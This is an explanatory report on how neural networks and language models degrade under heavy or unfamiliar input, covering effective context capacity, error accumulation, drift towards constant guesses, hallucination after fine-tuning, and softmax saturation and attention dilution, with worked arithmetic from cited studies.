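# How neural networks fail when given more input than they can process

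## What it means for a neural network to be overloaded

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Developers set the details of that arithmetic by training the network, which means adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until it produces the right outputs for example data. Language models, which continue text, and image classifiers are both neural networks.

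A network is overloaded when it accepts an input but handles its parts less reliably than it would handle each part alone. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found that language models judged 97.8 to 99.7% of film reviews correctly when given one at a time. When one prompt held 1,000 or more records, no model returned the right total more than 40% of the time, averaged over review counting and other equally simple tasks. The individual reviews were no harder in the longer prompts, but the drop does not by itself show overload, because even a small, constant error rate per review can make a long count wrong.

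### How text moves through a language model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) puts a token at roughly four characters of English. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Training tends to give tokens with similar uses similar embeddings.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer first moves information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

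Attention is a weighted average. For the current token, the layer scores that token and each earlier one, giving higher scores to earlier tokens that look relevant. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total of the exponentials. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the tokens have values of 10, 20 and 30, the layer passes on about 14.2, which draws mostly on the first token but includes some of the others. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so adding a fourth token with a score of 0 would cut the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.61, even if the new token's content were useless.

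In these models, attention runs only backwards, from later tokens to earlier ones. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a question comes after a long document, the network processes the document without access to the question. Whatever it computes from the document must therefore serve any question that might come, and the relevant information must then reach the final position. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) similarly states that a correct prediction requires everything relevant about the input to be present in the final layer.

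The training distribution is the range of inputs developers trained the network on. Training corrects mistakes inside that range but doesn't ensure that the network will work outside it. The range includes input length, so a network trained mostly on short texts has had few corrections for how it links tokens 100,000 positions apart.

### What a network accepts and what it can use

The nominal capacity of a network is the largest input it accepts. For a language model this is the context window, which *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) defines as the most tokens, input and output combined, that the model can process at once. Two models with equal windows can hold different amounts of text because they split it into tokens differently. Service providers also fill part of the window with their own instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) records an extreme case. OpenAI documents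 a window of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.4-mini, but its interface consistently rejected prompts of about 300,000 tokens and refused some of about 250,000. The experimenters settled on 220,000. They suspected a hidden system prompt, though space reserved for the answer would also explain part of the gap.

Overload concerns only text that reaches the network. When a conversation exceeds the context window, some chat services silently drop the oldest part, but this isn't overload because the network never receives the dropped text.

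Effective capacity is the load up to which a model handles each item about as reliably as it handles one item alone. It is often far smaller than nominal capacity. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites a finding that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained for inputs of 128,000 tokens, used only about 64,000 effectively. In *DYCP* (2026), GPT-4o, also with a 128,000-token window, had trouble with dialogues of 25,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1, with a million-token window, handled the same dialogues much more reliably. The paper suggests that a token limit may describe throughput more than working memory. The comparison shows that 25,000 tokens is not too much for every transformer, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell why GPT-4o had trouble.

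Any figure for effective capacity depends on a standard of success. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) sets the "effective context window" at the point where reasoning quality drops more than is acceptable, so the user must decide what is acceptable. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, set the standard in advance at 95% of replacements made correctly. He gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*" and found that it could meet this standard with about 37 or 38 rules, although the model accepts 128,000 tokens. When every distinct word in the text needed replacing, the figure fell to 18 or 19. These numbers come from one researcher and one small model released in 2024, so the method is more generally useful than the values.

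Effective capacity also depends on the question. Schnabel and colleagues gave models collections of hotel reviews and asked them either to find the one negative review or to decide whether most reviews were positive. The models did far better at finding the single review, although both tasks used the same kind of text. The proposed explanation is a limit on "effective bandwidth", the amount of information a model can accurately pass from earlier tokens to later ones. Schnabel and colleagues formalize this by splitting an input at an arbitrary point and letting information cross the split only through a fixed-size summary, written before the second part is available, and direct attention to a fixed number of earlier tokens. A model can find an item at a known place by attending to one token, but to decide a majority it needs a running count, whose size grows with the input.

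The memory needed to keep a count grows slowly. A count up to 1,000 fits in ten binary digits, and a large model holds thousands of numbers for each token. Lack of room in the architecture is therefore a poor explanation for the failures, and Schnabel and colleagues say they do not know the root cause. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested without step-by-step reasoning did no better than guessing on their hard problems at a length of 200. OpenAI's o3, which could write out thousands of tokens of intermediate work, performed extremely well on the same problems. A model's capacity when it must answer at once may be of little use in predicting how well it does the same task when it can write out intermediate steps.

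### Four kinds of load and four stages of failure

Researchers have no single term for this subject. They write about context rot, effective length, effective bandwidth or multi-instance processing, depending on what they varied. This report's grouping by four kinds of load and four stages of failure is provisional and is not established in the literature.

An experimenter can load a network by making its input longer, adding items, making the items more alike, or moving the input away from the training data. With film reviews, that could mean padding each review with plot summary, adding more reviews, choosing reviews that differ by a single word, or using reviews written in a dialect that was rare in training. Outside the laboratory, these changes tend to occur together. For example, a thousand reviews make a long prompt, and many of them will be similar.

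The stages describe where the intended meaning got lost.

| Stage | What the network must do | How a review count can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Turn the input into numbers | "A failure" and "hardly a failure" receive nearly the same numbers |
| Storage | Keep those numbers distinct as more text arrives | The verdicts on two reviews blur together |
| Selection | Find the relevant part when it matters | Attention falls on a neighbouring review |
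| Use | Act correctly on what it found | Every verdict is right and the total is wrong |

A wrong answer looks much the same whichever stage produced it, so finding the stage that failed requires changing the task. When Chen and colleagues asked for a verdict on every record before the total, some answers had every verdict right but the total wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models were much more accurate at either looking up numbers or keeping a running sum than at doing both together. A network can evidently pass a test of each stage and still fail a task that needs both.

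### Telling overload from accumulated error

Suppose that a network gets each item wrong with chance e, that e stays the same however many items there are, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all n items come out right is then

(1 − e)^n.

If the per-item error rate is 1%, an answer covering 80 items is entirely right 45% of the time. At 5%, the figure is 1.7%. A network whose per-item error rate stays constant is no more overloaded at 80 items than at one, but its whole-answer score still falls steeply as items are added. A rising per-item error rate therefore shows overload, provided the items have not become harder, but a falling whole-answer score alone does not.

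This check is necessary for the film reviews because even at 99.7% accuracy, 1,000 independent judgments would all be right only about 5% of the time, although the total can still be exact if the errors cancel. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by using only records that every model in a screening group had judged correctly when given each record on its own.

Kutomanov reports figures from Harada and colleagues that illustrate the test. GPT-4o met a single formatting requirement 94% of the time. When given ten requirements at once, it met all of them in 21% of answers. A constant 6% error rate per requirement would predict 54%, so accumulated errors explain only part of the fall. The model's success rate per requirement also dropped, from 94% to 85%, which would predict that it meets all ten in 20% of answers, close to the observed 21%.

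Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. At s = 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore let a model reliably complete many more steps. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that steps are independent, and that the model doesn't correct its own mistakes. Their experiment then tested whether accuracy stays constant.

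Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A steady accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, so it could not show whether the models became less accurate during a run. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately and counted an update as right if the model added the correct number, even to a wrong total. This per-turn accuracy fell as the turns went on.

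Per-item error can rise for more than one reason. By the hundredth turn, a model has a longer input and, usually, a history of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the effects of length and past mistakes by writing the history themselves. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which points to length. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further. In the largest models they tested this way, with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone barely reduced accuracy over 100 turns, but inserted mistakes still did. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Part of what looks like overload in a long session may therefore be a tendency to continue a pattern of errors.

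The assumption that errors are independent is also less safe than it seems. A model can garble dozens of items in one answer and make no errors in another, even when the prompts are equally long. When errors cluster this way, more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts from the average error. Measuring the per-item error directly avoids this problem, but its margin of error must still account for the clustering. Kutomanov cites work in which naive error margins on real datasets were too small by a factor of up to three.

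### What a load experiment must hold fixed

First, adding items can make each one harder. In the formatting experiment above, all ten requirements applied to the same piece of text, so each new one narrowed the ways of satisfying the others. Kutomanov's code-writing tests give a clearer example. Two models kept lines under 80 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% when five other style rules also applied. Some of that drop occurs because the rules are harder to satisfy together, and it would remain for a network that could hold any number of rules. His word-replacement task avoids this problem because applying one rule never changes what another requires, but few people would ever set such a task.

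Tests of overload need to control for position because models often use material at the beginning or end of a prompt better than material in the middle. Adding items moves some of them to positions the model uses less well. An experimenter can shuffle the order and repeat the test, as Chen and colleagues did, or record each item's position and estimate the effect of position separately.

Adding items to an input also makes it longer unless the experiment controls for length. To separate the two effects, an experiment can pad each item with irrelevant text while keeping the number of items fixed, or add items while keeping the total length fixed. The padding must be clearly irrelevant, because filler that resembles the items would add to the load.

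The scoring method can change the result as much as the load does. For the answers with ten formatting requirements, a program that checked each rule found 21.3% fully correct, while a language model acting as judge passed 65.7%. A test that accepts only the exact total also ignores the size of the error, giving zero both to a count that is off by one and to a count that is off by 300.

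## Inputs that are unfamiliar or unusually large

A network can fail on a single short input if that input differs enough from its training data. Such an out-of-distribution input might be a badly blurred photograph, a question about an obscure person, or a number far larger than any in the training set. Errors accumulating across many items can't explain this kind of failure, because there is only one item.

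In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less familiar, networks' predictions tended to drift towards a constant value. This value was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. The common view had been that networks respond to unfamiliar or unusually large inputs erratically and with high confidence.

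### The drift towards a constant guess

The best constant guess is the single output that gives the lowest average error over the training data. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the frequency of each class. If 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs, the best constant guess is "70% cat, 30% dog". For a network that predicts a number and learns from squared errors, it is the average of the training labels. For a network that predicts a number with a margin of uncertainty, it is the average label with a wide margin.

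Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each network on less familiar versions of its data. They added digital corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and blurred a set of faces whose ages the network had to predict. Other shifts came from real variation. Networks trained on ordinary photographs received sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, and a network trained on skin images from one country received images from another. The one text dataset contained Amazon reviews, and the test reviews came from customers who did not appear in the training data.

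To measure how far each test set was from the training data, the researchers trained a simple second classifier to tell the two sets apart. The score was the average probability this classifier assigned to test items being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it could not distinguish the sets, and a score of 1 means it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the best constant guess. This held for networks that predicted classes, numbers and rewards, and for both transformers and convolutional networks, a common design for images.

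The networks that predicted their own margin of uncertainty gave wider margins on unfamiliar inputs. Shrinking outputs therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, because they would make a classifier look less certain but would make these margins narrower.

The measurements have weaknesses. The distance score shows how easy two datasets are to tell apart, not how hard the second one is for the network. A test set containing only one common type of training image would score high even though the network might handle it well. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this choice may have caused some of the drift there.

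### How the signal shrinks

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function to the result. The biases are the same for every input, so an input can affect what the network computes only through the multiplication by the weights.

Training tends to produce weights that respond strongly to a few patterns common in the training data and weakly to everything else. Suppose a layer has weights (2, 0) and a bias of 1. A familiar input arrives as (3, 0.5), and the layer outputs 2 × 3 + 0 × 0.5 + 1 = 7. An unfamiliar input arrives as (0.5, 3), which is just as large, but its larger component is multiplied by zero, so the output is 2. The bias supplies a seventh of the first output and half of the second. If this happens in layer after layer, the bias terms eventually supply nearly all of the output.

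Kang and colleagues checked these steps by giving rotated digits to a small network trained on handwritten digits, and noisy images to a network trained on CIFAR-10. As the rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of each internal representation lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights responded most. In the later layers, the signal through the weights shrank relative to the signal from familiar inputs, and the effect grew with depth. They then calculated what the network would output if a late layer received no signal, leaving only the remaining biases. This output closely matched the best constant guess. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs.

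This is a failure of encoding because the later layers retain too little information about the input to distinguish unfamiliar images from each other. Selecting or using the remaining information better at the end could not recover what was lost.

The accompanying theory covers a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes and uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If such a network fits enough training data, its representations of familiar inputs must be fairly large. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, training also pushes each layer's weights towards responding to a single direction. If an input's representation has only a small component in that direction at any one layer, the final output is small.

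The theory also shows that the value of a bias added at the last layer depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. If those examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the full training set, the bias approximates the best constant guess. Kang and colleagues hypothesise, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs will miss the favoured direction because training never adjusts the network for such inputs.

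Some unfamiliar inputs move a network's predictions away from the constant guess. Kang and colleagues saw this when they altered handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels in whatever way most increases the network's error. The altered digits produced larger representations than the originals at every layer they measured. In the network that predicted age from faces, blur moved predictions towards the constant guess, but scattered noise on the pixels moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If they are right, an unfamiliar input causes drift towards the constant guess when it activates few of the features a network has learned, and a confident error when it activates the wrong ones.

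### When a constant guess leads to abstention

A predictable failure can be useful if the constant guess leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. The network could name a class or abstain, earning 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it to predict the reward for each of the eleven options, then chose the one with the highest predicted reward.

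Without seeing the image, any given class has a one in ten chance of being right, so its average reward is

(1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × −4) = −3.5.

Abstaining earns a reward of 0, so a network that has drifted all the way to the constant guess will abstain, even though nobody trained it to recognize unfamiliar images. Drifting part of the way can be enough. If the predicted reward for the class it ranks highest falls linearly from 1 towards −3.5, it drops below zero after about 22% of the distance.

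In tests on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training. Their average reward also fell further than that of the networks that abstained. On familiar images, the two kinds of network earned similar rewards.

The caution depends on the class frequencies as well as the rewards. If one class made up 90% of the training data, the constant guess for that class's reward would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and a network that drifted toward the constant guess would name that class for every unfamiliar image. Kang and colleagues do not claim that their method beats the best existing ways of deciding when to abstain.

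### Why confident errors still happen

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that scaling up an input generally pushes a ReLU network's confidence toward 1, which seems to conflict with the drift. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs change linearly with the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one score's lead over the others grows without limit, and softmax turns that lead into a probability that approaches 1.

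For example, if one class's score grows by 2 and another's by 1 each time the multiplier rises by 1, the gap between them equals the multiplier, ignoring any constant difference. The favoured class's probability then rises from 73% at a multiplier of 1 to more than 99.99% at 10, even if the input has nothing to do with either class.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger numbers until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median multiplier was 8.1. The results were no longer valid images, because many pixel values exceeded the permitted maximum. But when they clipped the values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

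Their results on ordinary unfamiliar images are closer to those of Kang and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Its confidence fell towards the 10% of the constant guess but stayed far above it. A network can therefore become less confident on unfamiliar images and still make many confident errors.

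Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, reconcile the findings by separating types of network. When a network has many inputs, bounded outputs and normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network to a standard range), its output tends to drift to a constant. A network that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs, without normalization, tends to diverge. They trained networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3. Above 3, a ReLU network's output follows nearly a straight line, roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it would give about 27 instead of 36. The error grows without limit as x increases.

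Good evidence suggests that normalization can stop this growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide networks, one normalization layer placed anywhere keeps the average trained output bounded however extreme the input is. Small real networks behaved the same way in their experiments. But a bounded answer can still be wrong, and Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a wildly large number because people are less likely to suspect it.

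Kang and colleagues saw the same internal trends in networks with and without normalization, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. How an input is unfamiliar also seems to matter. Multiplying an image makes its signal larger along directions to which the weights may already respond, while rotation and blur can move the signal into directions to which they don't respond. The theory behind the drift assumes that no input exceeds a fixed size, whereas the proof by Hein and colleagues multiplies inputs without limit, so both can be right.

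Developers can also train against confident errors. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalized confidence on those images and on the variations of them that raised confidence most. This raised the median multiplier for the CIFAR-10 network from 8.1 to 45.3 without increasing its error rate on ordinary test images, but a large enough multiplier still produced near-certainty. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the network's structure by adding an extra class. It proves that, in ReLU classifiers, the extra class's probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the training data.

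### Blind guesses by language models

Language models often invent an answer when a question concerns something they never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that these inventions follow a rule similar to the one for the drift in image networks. Their rule concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of the answers they want.

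Some of those examples will contain questions about facts the model hasn't learned. It can't easily learn to work out the right answers from the questions, but it can reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and suggest that the model falls back on it whenever it is later given an unfamiliar question. This guess reflects only the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data, whereas the image networks' constant output reflected all of their training data.

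They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions with four options. They judged how familiar a question was by how much probability the model gave the correct answer before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model. In the first, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly among A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both versions favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version approached equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second approached 50% B and 50% C.

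A second experiment used short trivia questions. When the fine-tuning data contained the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more false answers to unfamiliar questions. When the data instead paired unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to them. A third version was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not matched to the questions unfamiliar to the model. It said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so the number of such answers alone did not teach the model when to abstain.

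Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, gave a comparable result. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored (1/4 × 2) + (3/4 × −3) = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

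The same effect can make the scores unreliable. Developers often train a second network, a reward model, to produce them, and its input can also include claims it can't check. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts written by GPT-3.5, which could contain true claims unknown to Llama 2. This reward model scored unfamiliar claims far too highly. They trained another on texts written by Llama 2, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it did not overrate them. They then used each reward model to train a model that wrote biographies. The average share of true facts was 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second, compared with 47% before reinforcement learning. For plot summaries of films and books, it was 54% with the first and 80% with the second, compared with 45% before.

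Of the four stages, encoding fits this failure best. The model can read the question, but its internal representation lacks a useful link to the answer. That link was missing from the start rather than lost under load. Fine-tuning determines whether the model abstains or invents an answer.

These experiments used one fairly small model from 2023, fine-tuned for narrow tasks. Kang and colleagues also note that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. Work from 2025 and 2026 has used newer models to study the related question of whether teaching a model new facts makes it less reliable on other facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that the model began giving overconfident wrong answers at the same time as it began to acquire knowledge. Fine-tuning it on new individuals then quickly damaged its knowledge of earlier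 ones.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) examined hallucinations after training on unknown facts in several models, including Qwen3-8B-Base, from 2025. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, with a comparison group trained only on known facts. It then tested the models on well-known facts left out of the fine-tuning. Errors on these questions are not blind guesses, because the models knew the answers beforehand. A direct test of blind guessing in a current model would change the answers paired with unfamiliar training questions and check whether the model's replies to new unfamiliar questions changed to match.

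### When one large value takes all the attention

Very large values can cause a different failure inside attention. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to decide whether every number in a list was positive. The training numbers came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nearly all lay between −3 and 3. The models did well on similar numbers, even in lists much longer than those in training. But when a list contained a number such as 70, the model put almost all its attention on that number and classified the whole list as positive, even if other numbers were negative.

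These models turned each number into an embedding by multiplying it by a fixed list of weights, so a number 70 times as large had an embedding 70 times as long. Attention scores come from multiplying embeddings together, so a very long embedding can produce a score far above the rest. Softmax then turns that gap into a much larger gap in attention weights.

Suppose that a list has n tokens and that the highest score exceeds every other score by at least d. Dividing each exponential in the softmax by the largest one turns the top token's share into 1 and every other token's share into at most e^(−d). There are n − 1 other tokens, so the top token's attention weight is at least

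1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−d)).

Suppose there are 100 tokens and the top token's score is at least 10 higher than any other. For every 1 the top token contributes to the softmax sum, the other 99 together contribute at most 99 × 0.0000454, or about 0.0045, so the top token receives at least 0.995 of the attention. This is softmax saturation, the opposite of attention dilution, in which added tokens reduce the weight on the relevant one.

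The gap needed to guarantee that the largest weight is close to 1 grows with the number of tokens. Naim and colleagues suggest that a gap of about 4 is enough, but this holds only for short lists. A gap of 4 guarantees a weight of 0.86 with 10 tokens but only 0.36 with 100. Guaranteeing 0.99 with 100 tokens requires a gap of about 9.2.

The failure occurs at selection. When Naim and colleagues gave the model a single number and asked for its sign, it was right every time, even for numbers drawn from a distribution 29 times as wide as the training distribution. The model had therefore encoded large numbers well enough for the task. Versions with only attention layers failed in the same way as full transformers, which also suggests that the problem lies in attention.

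In a second task, the model saw pairs of numbers that followed a rule of the form ax + b and had to predict the next result. With ordinary inputs, its average squared error was 0.000064. The researchers then drew only the first input from a wider distribution. The error rose to 0.05 when that distribution was 10 times as wide and to 2.20 when it was 100 times as wide. Always answering zero would give an average squared error of 2, because a, b and the other inputs all came from the standard distribution, so one extreme input had made the other examples almost useless to the model.

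Naim and colleagues argue that the architecture causes the problem and that larger models share it. Their results on language models are less clear. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B handled large numbers in a list, although they could run only a few test batches, and Llama 3.3 70B handled unusual numbers better than the smaller model did without fine-tuning. Both still failed on longer lists. Language models read a number as one or more text tokens with learned embeddings, so a larger number need not have a longer embedding vector. The experiments on small models show that a large enough score gap disables attention, but they do not measure how often ordinary text produces such a gap.

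Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax did not help, and neither did several existing alternatives to softmax. Naim and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, as a power of the score. In a simple version, a positive score s counts as (1 + s)². If one token scores 12 and 99 others score 2, the top token counts as 169 and the others as 9 each, so the top token receives about 16% of the attention instead of more than 99%. Models with a trainable version of this function made fewer errors on lists with extreme values, but they still performed poorly when both the inputs and the rule differed strongly from training. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 114 million parameters, far fewer than the language models in common use. A slower-growing function also makes it harder for a model to concentrate its attention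 on one token when that token alone holds the answer.

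## Attention spread over a growing list

Attention dilution is the opposite of the softmax saturation described above. The right item may still have the highest score, but its attention weight falls because each added item takes a small share of the total.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied dilution by training a small network with a single attention head (one set of attention weights) to find the largest item in a list. They trained it on lists of 5 to 16 items and then gave it lists of up to 16,384. The right answer depends on one item, so the head should put nearly all its weight on that item however long the list is. Veličković and colleagues proved that softmax can't keep concentrating attention this way as a list grows without limit.

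### Why the largest weight must fall

Suppose that every score lies between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and that these limits stay the same as the list grows. The spread is δ = M − m. An item gets its largest possible weight when it scores M and the other n − 1 items all score m. Its exponential is then e^M and the others add up to (n − 1)e^m, so its weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−δ)).

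Because the spread is constant, the second term in the denominator grows with the length of the list, and the weight falls towards zero. The earlier formula for softmax saturation has the same form, but it gave the minimum weight for an item that scores clearly higher than the rest, while this one gives the maximum weight for any item.

If the winner leads every other item by 10, it gets a weight of 0.96 among 1,000 items. Among 1,000,000 items the same lead gives it 0.02. Getting back to 0.96 takes a lead of about 16.9. The extra 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, because the list is 1,000 times as long. In general, holding the winner's weight at w requires a lead of

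ln((n − 1) × w / (1 − w)),

so each doubling of the list adds about 0.7 to the lead it needs. That is a modest demand, but a network whose scores have a ceiling can't meet it forever.

Transformers that read text have such a ceiling. Their vocabulary is finite, so their embeddings all lie within a bounded region. The steps that transform each token separately are continuous functions, which turn one bounded region into another. Attention produces weighted averages, which can't lie outside the range of the values being averaged. The scores therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the input. Besides the finite vocabulary and continuous layers, the proof assumes that attention runs over the whole input and that softmax has a fixed temperature (explained below) above zero.

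### What the proof leaves open for trained models

The theorem guarantees that dilution happens eventually, but the length at which it matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread across heads of 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, two open models from Google, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With a spread of 5.7, no token in a file that long can get more than about 7% of a head's attention.

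Some heads had far wider spreads. The widest in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which keeps the cap on a single token's weight above one half until the input reaches roughly 2.6 million tokens. The widest in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which keeps the cap above one half past 100 trillion tokens. If a model looks up facts with a few heads like these, the theorem places no useful limit on those lookups at any input length people use today. But these caps describe the best case, in which every other token has the lowest possible score. Tokens that score close to the top one reduce its weight at much shorter lengths. The spreads were also measured on a single file, and other text could give different ones.

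The theorem is also about individual tokens. If the number of relevant tokens grows with the input, their combined attention weight can stay high while each one's share shrinks.

A small weight doesn't have to produce a wrong answer, because later layers may be able to amplify a weak signal. Veličković and colleagues prove that errors occur once the weight is too small for the computer's number format to represent. For example, suppose a list has one large item and many copies of a smaller one. If the large item's weight rounds to zero, the network gives the same output as it would for a list containing only the smaller item. When the two lists have different correct answers, it must get at least one wrong.

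### Finding the largest of 16,384 items

In the experiment, each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The results below are averages over ten training runs. The last column shows a remedy that the next part explains.

| Items in the list | Accuracy with ordinary softmax | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
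|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Plots of the attention weights fit the theory. With 16 items, the head focused cleanly on the largest. As the researchers kept doubling the list, the weights became closer to equal. A head with equal weights outputs the average of all the items. The ten classes are about equally common among those items, so the network's answer is a guess.

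Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation, because the longer lists were also harder. Veličković and colleagues drew the priorities at random from the same range at every length, so the priorities were closer together in longer lists. The gap between the highest and second highest of n priorities averages 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A test of dilution alone would keep this gap fixed and add only items with clearly lower priorities. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the failure would remain in such a test.

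The researchers also used a text prompt to ask Gemma 2B for the largest number in a sequence, and the entropy of its attention weights rose as the sequence got longer. Entropy measures how evenly an attention head spreads its weights. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln(n) when n tokens share it equally. Because that maximum rises with n, entropy can rise on longer inputs even when the right token still gets much more weight than any other.

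### Sharpening attention as the input grows

Softmax has a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the exponential. A temperature of 0.5 turns a lead of 10 into a lead of 20, and a temperature of zero gives all the weight to the highest score. Zero would prevent dilution, but Veličković and colleagues argue that it would reduce accuracy, because on long lists the highest score sometimes goes to the wrong item, while softer weights still include the right item in the average.

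One proposed remedy, adaptive temperature, sets an attention head's temperature from the entropy of its weights. It sharpens weights that are spread out and never flattens them. Applying it to the trained network, with no other changes, produced a small but statistically reliable improvement on long lists. At 1,024 items, accuracy had fallen by about 45 points, and the method recovered 4 of them.

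Adaptive temperature worked better when the model was trained with it. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks written out as text, such as sorting, using adaptive temperature during both training and testing. This beat ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all the tasks. Applying the formula only at test time did not work well, partly because a number in text often takes up several tokens, and the model shouldn't be forced to attend to just one of them. The researchers call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

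A temperature that keeps falling as the input grows does escape it. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplied each score by s × ln(n), where s is a number that each head learns. A lead of d then gives the winner a weight of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1) × n^(−sd)).

If s × d is greater than 1, the power of n shrinks faster than the number of other items grows, so the highest-scoring item's weight approaches 1 instead of 0. When s is 0.43 and that item scores 5 higher than every other item (d = 5), its weight among 1,000 items is more than 0.999, compared with 0.13 under ordinary softmax.

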